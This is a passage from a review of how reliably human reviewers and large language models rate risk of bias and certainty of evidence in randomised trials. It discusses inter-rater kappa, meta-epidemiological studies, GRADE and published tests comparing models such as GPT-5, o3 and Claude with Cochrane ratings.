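In *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* (2014), Armijo-Olivo, Ospina and colleagues had a panel re-rate the risk of bias in 109 physical therapy trials from 17 Cochrane reviews without seeing Cochrane's ratings. Kappa between the panel and Cochrane was 0.62 for sequence generation but 0.02 for the overall rating. Two panel reviewers working separately reached a kappa of 0.55 on the overall rating. The panel and Cochrane disagreed mainly over how to treat trials with gaps or flaws. The panel rated 45 trials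 "unclear" that Cochrane's reviewers had rated high risk. When the researchers rated each meta-analysis as a whole, ten of the 17 were high risk based on Cochrane's judgements but "unclear" based on the panel's.

Some of this disagreement came from poor record-keeping. Twelve of the 17 reviews did not say clearly which outcome their ratings applied to, so the panel may have rated a different outcome. RoB 2 addresses this by tying each assessment to a single result.

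*Inter-review agreement of risk-of-bias judgments varied in Cochrane reviews* (Könsgen, Barcot and colleagues, 2020) compared 53 Cochrane reviews on tobacco that shared trials, 376 trials in all. *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database* (Moseley, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) did the same for 74 physical therapy trials that each appeared in more than one review. The kappas from the three studies are below.

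| RoB 1 item | Armijo-Olivo: within the panel | Armijo-Olivo: panel and Cochrane | Könsgen: between reviews | Moseley: between reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence generation | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Allocation concealment | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Blinding of participants and personnel | 0.56 | 0.15 | not calculable | −0.04 |
| Blinding of outcome assessment | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
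| Incomplete outcome data | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Selective reporting | 0.50 | 0.13 | not calculable | 0.45 |

Agreement on sequence generation is good everywhere, probably because the rating depends on a fact that a trial report either states or omits. Agreement on missing data is poor between teams but good within the panel, which had a rule that a trial was at low risk if it analysed everyone as assigned and lost no more than 20% of participants. The kappa of −0.04 for blinding is misleading, since the reviews agreed on 89% of those trials. Trials can rarely blind patients to exercise, so nearly every rating was the same. Kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance, which is high when ratings vary so little.

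In *Disagreements in risk of bias assessment for randomised controlled trials*, Bertizzolo, Bossuyt and colleagues (2019) examined why review teams rate the same trial differently. They found 1,604 trials that more than one Cochrane review had rated. Agreement ranged from 57% for incomplete outcome data to 81% for sequence generation. For half the sample, they read the reviewers' written justifications and, where necessary, the trial reports. Reviewers seldom overlooked something in the report. In sequence generation, 24% of disagreements arose because one team had extra information, usually from writing to the trialists. Far more often, in 65% to 90% of disagreements depending on the item, the teams had the same information and interpreted it differently. For sequence generation, most of these cases involved reports that called the trial "randomised" without describing how. Some reviewers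 accepted the word and rated the risk of bias low, while others rated it unclear.

Such disagreements are mostly mild. Only 3% of those on sequence generation were between a low rating and a high one. For incomplete outcome data the share was 33%, so a model's reference standard on that item may depend on which review the developer picked.

### How much detail a written standard needs

A more detailed standard might help if reviewers read the same words differently. Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)*, using a Cochrane review of cannabis for multiple sclerosis. Four raters first applied RoB 2 to five trials and agreed slightly less than chance would predict (−0.15). They then wrote an instruction document that explained how to answer each signalling question for this disease and treatment. Calibration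 and writing took about 40 hours. With the document, agreement rose to 0.11 on the first five trials and 0.42 on the next eleven, and the average time per trial fell from 168.5 minutes to 41.

The raters had the official RoB 2 guidance from the start but lacked decisions about their own topic, such as what a particular reason for dropping out implies about a patient with multiple sclerosis. A model that receives only the official guidance is in the same position as those raters before they wrote the document. The study can't show how much of the gain came from the document, because there was no comparison group and the raters were also getting practice. Even the highest agreement, 0.42, was only moderate.

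A small randomised experiment gives firmer evidence that detailed instruction helps. In *Effect of standardized training on the reliability*, da Costa, Beckett and colleagues (2017) assigned two physical therapy students to minimal training in RoB 1 and two to intensive training. Both pairs heard a one-hour lecture. The intensive pair also received precise decision rules and feedback on ten practice articles, about eight hours in all. Each pair then rated 56 trials. Kappa was at least 0.93 on every item for the intensively trained pair and at most 0.38 for the other pair.

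Agreement with two experienced raters improved much less. It ranged from 0.41 to 0.90 for the intensive pair and from 0.10 to 0.81 for the other pair, and only the gains on missing data and allocation concealment were statistically significant. The experienced raters used the same written rules, and one of them had taught the intensive pair, so even these figures partly measure how well the students learned their teacher's thresholds. Training a model on one team's ratings could likewise make it almost perfectly consistent with that team without showing whether other raters would agree.

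Other teams do choose different thresholds. Crocker, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-of-bias assessment using Cochrane's revised tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, assessed 860 results from 113 studies of services that help older people stay independent. They took "nearly all" participants to mean at most 5% were missing, while Minozzi's team set the limit at 10%. A trial that measured a continuous outcome, such as a disability score, and lost 8% of its participants would be at low risk of bias from missing data under Minozzi's rule but would get "some concerns" at best under Crocker's.

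The teams also treated statistical corrections for missing data differently. Minozzi's team accepted them as evidence that a result was unbiased, Crocker's accepted none, and D'Souza's accepted only the assumption that missing people had relapsed. When a report did not mention deviations caused by the trial setting, Crocker's team usually answered "no information", while D'Souza's answered "probably no". Each choice is defensible and each team was consistent, but a dataset that pooled their ratings would contain contradictory labels for similar trials.

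Crocker and colleagues found some of these rules unavoidable. When they first followed the guidance on missing data exactly, they rated almost every result high risk, even where about 5% of people had died in each group. They therefore reserved the high rating for trials that lost more than 45% of participants (a limit they call arbitrary), lost noticeably more from one group than the other, or explained their losses poorly. Even with these rules, they rated 72% of results high, 28% "some concerns" and none low, so a model trained on that review would have no examples of a low overall rating.

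A codebook does not guarantee agreement either. For *The Ergogenic Effect of Caffeine in Rodents*, three reviewers rated animal studies using a document that defined low, unclear and high risk for each domain, and supported every rating with a quotation or page reference. Their kappa was still only 0.26. Two reviewers agreed well with each other (0.74), but each agreed poorly with the third (0.10), who applied a more permissive threshold throughout. The team had discarded two earlier rounds because the reviewers' ratings were identical and it suspected copying. Developers who have several copies of one model rate the same trial should also be wary of perfect agreement.

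Detailed assessment also takes a lot of time. Crocker's team spent an average of 358 staff minutes on each study, counting two independent assessments and a meeting to reconcile them. The total was 591 hours for the 99 studies with complete records. The time required is one reason people are interested in having models do the work, and one reason careful reference standards are small.

Some methodologists want to simplify the standard rather than extend it. In *Development of ROBUST-RCT*, Wang, Keitz and colleagues (2025) tested a draft of their simpler instrument on junior reviewers. Four of the first five misjudged an item on whether trialists had analysed participants in their assigned groups. The developers removed the item from the core list and moved part of its content into an item on missing data. Later testers rated the core items correctly. When most careful readers get an item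 wrong, the item is poorly specified, and testing it with a few reviewers can reveal the problem.

In *Risk of Bias Assessment of Randomized Controlled Trials*, Pacheco and Riera (2025) recall a workshop where the audience still could not agree on how to approach RoB 2's first domain after two hours of discussion. But they also ask whether the simpler ROBUST-RCT will bring back old problems, because it resembles RoB 1, whose poor agreement was a reason for writing RoB 2. The evidence from RoB 1 supports their doubt, since its short instructions left teams to invent their own thresholds. Detailed guidance seems to help where reviewers must choose between ratings, with examples of borderline cases. Crocker and colleagues ask the developers of RoB 2 for this kind of guidance, and complain that parts of the existing guidance are too theoretical.

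D'Souza and colleagues note that reviews rarely report how their authors applied RoB 2. A model scored against such a review is therefore being tested on rules that it was not given. Developers need reviewers' ratings together with the rules each review team used to assign them.

### Agreement on GRADE

Raters using GRADE have sometimes agreed better. In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues, 2013), ten students and 15 members of the GRADE working group rated the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by general impression and then with GRADE. Agreement between two raters rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members. The members' unaided impressions agreed no better than the students', so the gain came from the method and the training in it. This is the best evidence here that written criteria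 produce more consistent ratings than expert intuition. However, the raters had just been trained together, and GRADE builds in some agreement by setting the starting level according to study design.

The pilot study of GRADE, *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations*, had less encouraging results. In it, 17 judges rated 12 sets of evidence, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0 to 0.82 across the sets. They agreed poorly on the balance of benefits and harms and on what to recommend, though they easily resolved most disagreements through discussion.

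*Applying the GRADE tool in systematic reviews* reports how well two reviewers agreed on each consideration when grading 51 outcomes in one review. Their kappa for the overall rating was 0.44. They agreed closely on whether the studies' results were consistent (0.84), less on risk of bias (0.41) and hardly at all on precision (0.18). Two people who haven't agreed on the smallest benefit that matters can read the same confidence interval differently, even though precision looks like the most mathematical of the considerations. One reviewer considered all the evidence direct, and the other agreed in only 41% of cases.

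Disagreement between human raters makes a model's score harder to interpret. If two competent teams agree at a kappa of 0.2, a model that agrees with one of them at 0.2 may be as good as the other team or may be making errors of its own, and a single set of ratings isn't enough to tell which. In 2026, researchers had two human groups and a model rate the same trials, which at least lets us measure how much the humans agreed on those trials.

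### Do flawed trials exaggerate?

To test validity, researchers need some sign of the truth that doesn't depend on the ratings. In meta-epidemiological studies, researchers look for one by collecting many meta-analyses and, within each, comparing the effects in trials with and without a safeguard such as allocation concealment. Trials in the same meta-analysis address roughly the same question, so a consistent difference between the two groups suggests bias. Comparing trials across topics would be misleading, because unblinded trials of surgery and blinded trials of pills differ in far more than blinding.

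The usual measure is a ratio of odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who have it divided by the number who don't, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. In the invented migraine example, the odds ratio is 0.50 in the first trial, which the reviewers rated high, and 0.80 in the other three combined. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of 0.62. A ratio below 1 means the flawed trial shows a larger benefit, but the 95% confidence interval here runs from 0.30 to 1.27, so the difference in this one meta-analysis could be due to bias or chance. Researchers therefore average the ratios over dozens or hundreds of meta-analyses.

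*Empirical evidence of bias* (Schulz and colleagues, 1995) made the method famous. It covered 250 trials from 33 meta-analyses. Trials with inadequate concealment exaggerated odds ratios by 41% on average, and trials without double-blinding by 17%. Later estimates are smaller. The BRANDO study, *Influence of reported study design characteristics on intervention effect estimates* (Savović, Jones and colleagues, 2012), combined data from seven earlier projects and covered 1,973 trials in 234 meta-analyses. The table gives its average ratios with 95% credible intervals (the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals).

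| Safeguard absent or unclear | All outcomes | Subjectively assessed outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequence generation | 0.89 (0.82 to 0.96) | 0.83 (0.74 to 0.94) |
| Allocation concealment | 0.93 (0.87 to 0.99) | 0.85 (0.75 to 0.95) |
| Double-blinding | 0.87 (0.79 to 0.96) | 0.78 (0.65 to 0.92) |

For the migraine tablet, about 374 in 1,000 people on placebo still had weekly attacks. If the tablet did nothing, a ratio of 0.93, the average bias from poor concealment, would make it seem to prevent weekly attacks in 17 people per 1,000. A ratio of 0.78, the figure for subjective outcomes without blinding, would raise that to 56. The reviewers estimated the real benefit at 51. Bias of average size can therefore produce an apparent benefit as large as many that doctors act on, particularly when the outcome is subjective.

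BRANDO relied on researchers' own classifications of the trials. The ROBES study (Savović, Turner and colleagues, 2018) used the RoB 1 ratings that Cochrane reviewers had published, so it tests those ratings directly. The average ratio comparing trials rated high or unclear risk with trials rated low risk was 0.91 for sequence generation, 0.92 for allocation concealment and 0.87 for blinding. The ratings are noisy, but they carry some information about bias.

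The evidence on blinding has since become less clear. In the MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (2020), Moustgaard and colleagues examined 1,153 trials in 142 meta-analyses. They analysed the blinding of patients, healthcare providers and outcome assessors separately, and found that lack of blinding in any of these groups did not exaggerate treatment effects on average. For unblinded patients who reported their own outcomes, the ratio was 0.91 (interval 0.61 to 1.34), so a bias as large as BRANDO's remains possible. For unblinded assessors of subjective outcomes, it was 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18), which is harder to reconcile with a large average effect. They concluded that blinding may matter less than people think or that their method had missed its effect, and advised trialists to keep blinding until someone repeats the study.

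Findings on concealment also conflict. Armijo-Olivo and colleagues cite some studies that estimated effects were exaggerated by 18% in trials with inadequate concealment and by 9% in trials without double-blinding, and others in which the sounder trials showed larger effects.

Two weaknesses of the method bias its results in opposite directions. Trials with poor concealment also tend to be smaller and worse in other ways, so some of the bias attributed to poor concealment may have other causes. Unreliable ratings make the effect look smaller, because mislabeled trials make the two groups more alike. If poor concealment truly gives a ratio of 0.80 but a fifth of the trials in each group are mislabeled, the measured ratio is about 0.87. Given how often teams disagree on concealment, its true effect could be larger than the published averages.

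These are also averages across many trials, so they are little help in judging how far any one result is from the truth. A trial at high risk of bias may still have the right answer, and the evidence doesn't justify a model dismissing every such trial as wrong. Studies of separate safeguards also support RoB 2 less directly than RoB 1, because RoB 2 ratings depend on chains of judgements about a single result.

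### Quality scores and GRADE's predictions

Small differences between tools can reverse a conclusion. In *The Hazards of Scoring the Quality of Clinical Trials for Meta-analysis* (1999), Jüni, Witschi and colleagues scored 17 trials on 25 published quality scales and used each scale to divide the trials into high and low quality. The trials compared two forms of heparin, a blood thinner, for preventing clots after surgery.

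With six of the scales, the high-quality trials showed almost no advantage for the newer heparin, while the low-quality trials showed a significant one. With seven others, the pattern was reversed. With the remaining 12, both groups of trials gave similar results. A reviewer who trusted only the high-quality trials could therefore have recommended either drug, depending on the scale. Whether the people assessing the outcome knew the treatment was more informative than the total scores. Trials in which they knew it exaggerated the newer drug's benefit by 35% on average, though the confidence interval was wide (1% to 57%).

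Cochrane abandoned summary scores, but ratings still depend on the tool when two tools give similar names to different criteria. Moseley and colleagues compared RoB 1 with the PEDro scale, which physiotherapists use, on 1,442 trials. PEDro raters judged that 97% of the trials had random allocation, while Cochrane's reviewers rated only 51% at low risk of bias on sequence generation, because RoB 1 requires the report to describe the method. Agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.05). If a model is asked whether a trial was "properly randomised", either answer could be right by one of the two tools, so an instruction to assess quality has to name the tool.

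Under GRADE, high-certainty estimates should change little as new studies appear, and low-certainty estimates should change more often. Gartlehner and colleagues tested this in *The predictive validity of quality of evidence grades for the stability of effect estimates was low* (2016). They started from Cochrane reviews whose evidence had reached high certainty and prepared 160 documents representing bodies of evidence of varying quality on the same questions. Experienced reviewers graded these using the version of GRADE that US government-funded review centres follow. The researchers then checked whether each estimate agreed with the later, high-certainty one.

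The grades were poor predictors of whether an estimate would hold up. Estimates with high grades were less stable than users of reviews expect, and those with low grades were more stable. The concordance index, which is the chance that an estimate that held up had received a higher grade than one that didn't, was between 0.56 and 0.58, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The test included only questions that research eventually settled, and low-certainty evidence on questions that never attract good trials may be much less trustworthy. An estimate can also remain stable without being true if every new trial repeats the same flaw.

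If a model matches its wording to GRADE, and the grades behind "probably reduces" and "may reduce" barely predict which estimates hold up, readers will take the difference between the two phrases to mean more than it does. The wording would still accurately convey what reviewers think of the evidence. But a developer who wants calibrated probabilities would have to check the grades against later results, as Gartlehner's team did, and adjust.

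### The objection to ranking evidence by design

Some philosophers of science object to ranking evidence by study type. In *Down with the Hierarchies* (2014), Jacob Stegenga argues that such rankings judge evidence by study design alone, when many other properties affect how strongly it supports a hypothesis. These include a study's size, how carefully it was run and whether it measured the right outcome, and a randomised trial can do worse on them than an observational study. He thinks no single ordering of designs can account for all these properties, and that reviewers should abandon hierarchies altogether. In *Herding QATs* (2015) he extends the criticism to quality assessment tools. Different tools weigh the same features differently, users of the same tool disagree with each other, and nobody has a principled way to choose the best tool. He concludes that the evidence does not determine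 a uniquely correct appraisal, and the heparin scales support his argument.

Nancy Cartwright's *Are RCTs the Gold Standard?* (2007) accepts that an ideal randomised trial proves that the treatment worked in at least some of the people studied, but objects that the proof covers only those people in those conditions. Applying the result elsewhere requires other knowledge, which the hierarchy ranks low or leaves out. In other work, she gives the example of a programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that taught mothers about nutrition and seemed to improve children's diets. A similar programme in Bangladesh failed, and a likely reason is that in many Bangladeshi households the men did the shopping and mothers-in-law controlled the food. Appraising the Indian study's internal soundness would not have revealed this.

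GRADE's defenders can reply that both objections apply better to the older hierarchies, which simply listed designs from best to worst. In GRADE, the design sets only a starting level, and other features then move the rating down or up. One of these features, indirectness, covers Cartwright's concern. Stegenga's alternative, which has no fixed criteria, would return reviewers to general impressions, and even GRADE's own experts agreed poorly when they relied on those.

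The reply answers the claim that GRADE looks only at design, but it answers the rest of the criticism less well. Design still determines the starting level of certainty, and knowledge of how a treatment works in the body has no starting level. One pair of reviewers agreed only 41% of the time on indirectness, the consideration that answers Cartwright. A model could also learn the crude hierarchy without the adjustments, because the word "randomised" is easier to find in a report than a difference between two populations. Test cases should therefore include weak trials that deserve low certainty and observational evidence strong enough to deserve higher certainty.

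## How closely do models match reviewers on randomised trials?

Researchers usually test this by giving a model the reports of trials that reviewers have already rated, along with instructions for the rating tool, and counting how often the model's ratings match the reviewers'. By November 2026 they had published more than a dozen such tests. For a trial's overall rating, kappa between model and reviewers ranges from 0.06 to 0.78. Much of this range comes from differences in the trials, reference standards and definitions of a match that the tests used.

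### The first tests

The early results conflicted. In *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2024), ChatGPT and Claude rated 30 trials between August and October 2023. ChatGPT's ratings matched the human ratings 84.5% of the time, and Claude's matched 89.5% of the time. At least four later teams adapted the study's prompt.

The task was easier than a full RoB 2 assessment. Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment*, call the results surprising. They point out that the trials came from only three reviews, the tool was a modified RoB 1 without an overall rating, and the analysis allowed only two ratings, low and high. They also cite a less favourable test in which GPT-4 applied RoB 2 to 157 trials from 34 Cochrane reviews, with a kappa of 0.16 for the overall rating.

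Eisele-Metzger and colleagues tested Claude 2 on 100 trials from 78 Cochrane reviews. They suspected the model had seen some of these reviews in training, so their main prompt gave detailed instructions but never named RoB 2. They used a separate prompt for each domain, ran each one three times and kept the most common rating. Claude 2 matched the Cochrane reviewers' overall risk-of-bias rating for 41% of trials (kappa 0.22). A much shorter prompt raised the match to 47% but lowered kappa to 0.19. Claude 3 Opus, which came out a few days after the main test, reached 45%, also with a kappa of 0.19.

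### Tests in 2025 and 2026

*Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings with Cochrane's and with new ratings by three reviewers. The researchers used six of the 46 sampled trials to develop a prompt, and the model rated the other 40 twice. For half of those 40, the question was the effect of being assigned to a treatment. On these 20 trials, the model's overall ratings matched Cochrane's 57.5% of the time and the new reviewers' 65% of the time.

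Two other teams tested GPT-4o. Taneri (2025), in *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence*, used RoB 2 on 84 trials, 60 of them from a single review of exercise for Parkinson's disease. Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, took 75 trials from 75 Cochrane reviews that used RoB 1. They gave the model only each trial's methods section because they planned the study when ChatGPT could take in only about 3,000 words.

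In *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT o3, DeepSeek v3, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Grok 3 on both Cochrane tools. The models used RoB 1 to rate 100 trials from Cochrane reviews and RoB 2 to rate another 100 from meta-analyses in four leading medical journals.

Two studies included GPT-5. Nagao and Kawakita compared it with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 180 trials from reviews in an obstetrics journal (*Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Evaluation of Risk-of-Bias*). Liang, Sheffield and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3-mini and GPT-3.5 on 97 trials from one Cochrane review of programmes by community health workers to prevent mental disorders (*Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, 2026).

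Two smaller tests need more careful interpretation. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, Lai, Lin and Liu (2026) had o3-mini rate 29 trials twice and counted "some concerns" and "high" as the same rating. In *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models*, Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues (2026) tried the simpler ROBUST-RCT instrument on nine trials.

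*Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-o3 with two separate human groups on the same 50 trials. The table gives the results of all these tests and the domain ratings from Huang and colleagues' benchmark.

| Study | Tool | Model | Trials | Reference standard | Agreement on overall rating, unless noted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
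| *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* | Modified RoB 1 | ChatGPT; Claude (2023) | 30 | Human reviewers | 84.5%; 89.5% (domains) |
| GPT-4 test cited by Eisele-Metzger and colleagues | RoB 2 | GPT-4 | 157 | Cochrane | κ 0.16 |
| Eisele-Metzger and colleagues | RoB 2 | Claude 2; Claude 3 Opus | 100 | Cochrane | 41%, κ 0.22; 45%, κ 0.19 |
| *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* | RoB 2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 (effect of assignment) | Cochrane; new reviewers | 57.5%; 65% |
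| Taneri | RoB 2 | GPT-4o | 84 | Cochrane | 59.5%, κ 0.51 |
| Rose and colleagues | RoB 1 | GPT-4o | 75 | Cochrane | 50.7%, κ 0.22 |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | RoB 1 | o3, DeepSeek v3, Gemini Flash 2.0, Grok 3 | 100 | Cochrane | κ 0.27 to 0.39 (domains) |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | RoB 2 | The same four | 100 | Journal meta-analyses | κ 0.06 to 0.13 |
| Nagao and Kawakita | RoB 2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet; GPT-4o; GPT-5 | 180 | Journal reviews | 43%; 45%; 60–62%, κ 0.36 to 0.40 |
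| Liang and colleagues | RoB 2 | GPT-3.5; o3-mini; GPT-5 | 97 | One Cochrane review | 74%, κ 0.42; 77%, κ 0.44; 91%, κ 0.78 |
| Lai and colleagues | RoB 2 | o3-mini | 29 | Cochrane | 79% and 86% (two categories) |
| Gandhi and colleagues | RoB 2 | o3 | 50 | Original reviewers; blinded panel | 36%, κ 0.14; 46%, κ 0.23 |
| Vidor and colleagues | ROBUST-RCT | GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 | 9 | The study's own reviewers | AC2 0.46 to 0.69 (items) |
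| Huang and colleagues | RoB 2 | Eight models, up to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 201 | Published ratings | 35% to 68% (domains) |

### What counts as a match

Several figures in the table depend on how the researchers scored agreement between ratings. Taneri's kappa of 0.51 uses quadratic weights, which give two ratings one step apart three-quarters of the credit for an exact match. Linear weights, which Gandhi and colleagues used, give half the credit and would lower Taneri's kappa to 0.40. Without weights, as in Nyrhi and colleagues' study, it would be 0.33.

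Merging categories has a larger effect. Lai and colleagues report 79% and 86%, the highest overall percentages for any model before GPT-5, but they count a model's answer of "some concerns" as a match when the reviewers answered "high". Merging the same two categories in Gandhi and colleagues' data would raise agreement between o3 and the blinded panel from 46% to 74%.

Percentage agreement is also hard to interpret when one rating dominates. Cochrane reviewers rated 53 of the 75 trials in Rose and colleagues' sample as high risk. A program that always answered "high" would have matched 71% of their ratings with a kappa of 0, while GPT-4o matched 51%. In the test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the new reviewers rated 15 of the 20 assignment trials "some concerns". A program that always gave that answer would have matched 75%, again with a kappa of 0, while the model matched 65%.

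### Two human groups and a model

Most of these studies compared a model with one set of human ratings, but Gandhi and colleagues had two. They randomly selected 50 meta-analyses that had used RoB 2 and one trial from each. The reviewers who wrote the meta-analyses had already rated these trials. Three of the study's authors then rated them without seeing the published ratings and settled disagreements by discussion, with a fourth author available to decide. In April and May 2025, the team gave o3 each article as a PDF in a new chat, with a prompt built from the RoB 2 guidance.

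| Overall rating | Exact agreement | Kappa, linear weights (95% CI) | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviewers and panel | 54% | 0.36 (0.15 to 0.55) | 0.46 |
| o3 and panel | 46% | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.43) | 0.33 |
| o3 and original reviewers | 36% | 0.14 (−0.04 to 0.30) | 0.15 |

The two human groups agreed with each other more than o3 agreed with either group on every measure, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. The order is less clear for individual domains. The median kappa across the five domains and the overall rating was 0.33 between o3 and the panel, compared with 0.28 between the two human groups.

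The weighted kappa of 0.14 for agreement with the original reviewers falls to 0.07 without weights. Nyrhi and colleagues independently found almost the same figure, 0.06, for o3 on a different set of 100 trials. The match suggests that o3, with prompts of this kind, agreed with published RoB 2 ratings only slightly more than chance would predict.

### Weak models or a noisy standard?

These results could mean that the models can't do the task, or that they do about as well as anyone could against ratings this unreliable. Nyrhi and colleagues lean towards the second explanation for RoB 2, noting that trained reviewers typically reach kappas of only 0.15 to 0.20 with each other. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues likewise observe that Claude 2's 0.22 is above the 0.16 that Minozzi's four raters reached.

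Both comparisons take their figure for human agreement from other trials, and that figure is one of the lowest in the literature. Minozzi's raters also worked alone, whereas Cochrane reviewers normally agree on a rating before publishing it, which should remove some individual mistakes. Human agreement was higher when researchers measured it on the same trials as the model, at 0.36 in Gandhi and colleagues' study. In the test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Cochrane teams and the new reviewers gave the same overall rating to 85% of the 20 assignment trials, while the model matched each group on 65% or less.

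Agreement between two human teams isn't a ceiling for a model either. Suppose that half of all trials are truly at high risk and half at low risk, and that two teams each get 80% of them right, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Chance agreement is 0.50, so kappa is (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.36, the same as between Gandhi and colleagues' human groups. A model that was always right would match each team on 80% of trials, for a kappa of 0.60, while a model as accurate as the teams would score 0.36. Models scoring 0.23 and 0.14 would be right on about 69% and 62% of trials. These numbers are only illustrative, because real ratings have three categories and human teams may share mistakes. They show that a noisy standard lowers every score, but a good model can still score higher than a weaker one.

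Gandhi and colleagues published every rating, which allows a more direct test of whether inconsistent human ratings explain o3's disagreement with reviewers. The two human groups gave the same overall rating to 27 trials. These should be the clearer cases, so o3 should do well on them if that inconsistency is the only problem. It matched the shared rating on 13 of the 27. Random guessing, with each rating used as often as o3 usually uses it, would have matched about nine. o3 gave a harsher rating than both human groups on 12 of the 14 trials it missed.

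On the 23 trials where the human groups disagreed, o3 sided more often with the panel (ten trials) than with the original reviewers (five), and matched neither on eight. Over all 50 trials, the original reviewers alone matched the panel on 14, and o3 alone matched it on ten. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time, so the data can't establish that o3 was a worse stand-in for the panel than the original reviewers were.

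How well o3 did also depends on which distinction matters to the user. It agreed with the panel on whether a trial was at low risk for 74% of trials, compared with 62% for the original reviewers. On whether a trial was at high risk, it agreed with the panel for 64%, compared with 86% for the original reviewers. The model was at least as close to the panel as another human team in picking out sound trials, but it was much worse at separating serious problems from moderate ones, which a meta-analyst would need it to do when excluding high-risk trials.

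Eisele-Metzger and colleagues checked the trial reports for 18 domain ratings where Claude 2 and the Cochrane reviewers gave opposite answers, one low risk of bias and the other high. They agreed with the Cochrane reviewers in six cases and with Claude 2 in none. In the other 12, they would have chosen the middle rating, "some concerns". Noise in the Cochrane ratings therefore contributed to even these disagreements, but correcting it would not have made any of Claude 2's 18 ratings right.

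Part of o3's deficit may come from how it was tested. Gandhi and colleagues' panel looked up trial registrations, while the prompt told o3 to judge strictly from what the article reported. The model could browse the web, but the researchers suspect this instruction discouraged it from checking registries. A human reviewer given the same instruction would probably also have rated gaps in the report more harshly.

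The evidence suggests that disagreement between reviewers explains why no model gets near a kappa of 1 on most sets of trials, but o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also made errors that a second human team mostly avoided. We don't know how newer models would compare with two human teams, because nobody has repeated Gandhi and colleagues' design with a newer model.

### Does the tool matter more than the model?

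Nyrhi and colleagues' results seem to show that agreement with reviewers depends on the risk-of-bias tool. The same four models reached kappas of 0.27 to 0.39 with RoB 1 but only 0.06 to 0.13 with RoB 2, a bigger gap than between any two models using the same tool. RoB 2 is more complex, so lower agreement would be unsurprising.

The comparison has three weaknesses, though. The models used the two tools on different trials. The RoB 1 ratings came from Cochrane reviews, and the RoB 2 ratings from journal articles whose authors may have applied the tool differently. The researchers also calculated kappa across the seven domains for RoB 1 but on the overall rating for RoB 2, which is harder to match.

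Other tests suggest that RoB 1, the older tool, isn't easy for models. In Rose and colleagues' study, GPT-4o reached a kappa of only 0.22 on the overall rating, about the same as Claude 2 with RoB 2, although GPT-4o saw only the methods sections. *ChatGPT-4o in risk of bias assessments in neonatology* (2025), which used RoB 1 according to Taneri, also concluded that the model's agreement with reviewers was insufficient. The high scores of 2023 may be due more to the choice between only low and high than to the age of the tool.

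ROBUST-RCT is a simpler tool with six core items. Reviewers rate the risk of bias for each item on a four-point scale from definitely low to definitely high. Vidor and colleagues drew 20 drug trials at random and excluded 11. Three medical students used the manual to rate the remaining nine, then reached a consensus. Four models rated the same articles using a prompt that explained the tool step by step.

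Each model made 54 final judgements, covering six items for each of nine trials. AC2 with the human consensus was 0.46 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.60 for GPT-4-turbo, 0.65 for Qwen3 and 0.69 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. AC2 often exceeds kappa for the same ratings, so these values may not show better agreement than the much lower kappas for RoB 2. In Gandhi and colleagues' study, AC2 for separate RoB 2 domains ranged from 0.56 to 0.87 across all pairs of raters. Models therefore show no clear advantage with the simpler instrument on the nearest comparable measure.

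The case is slightly stronger for human raters. The three students reached a kappa of 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.68) before they discussed their ratings. Vidor and colleagues compared this with Minozzi's 0.16, which was for the overall rating. The advantage is small compared with the 0.04 to 0.45 that Minozzi's raters reached on single domains, and nine trials are too few to confirm it.

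The evidence that the choice of model matters is clearer, because several teams ran different models on the same trials with the same tool. GPT-5 matched 60% to 62% of the overall ratings in Nagao and Kawakita's sample, compared with 45% for GPT-4o. In Liang and colleagues' sample, GPT-5 matched 91%, compared with 77% for o3-mini and 74% for GPT-3.5. The amount of reasoning a model does before answering also matters. When Liang and colleagues reran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, its accuracy on answers reduced to two categories fell from 89.5% to 77.7%.

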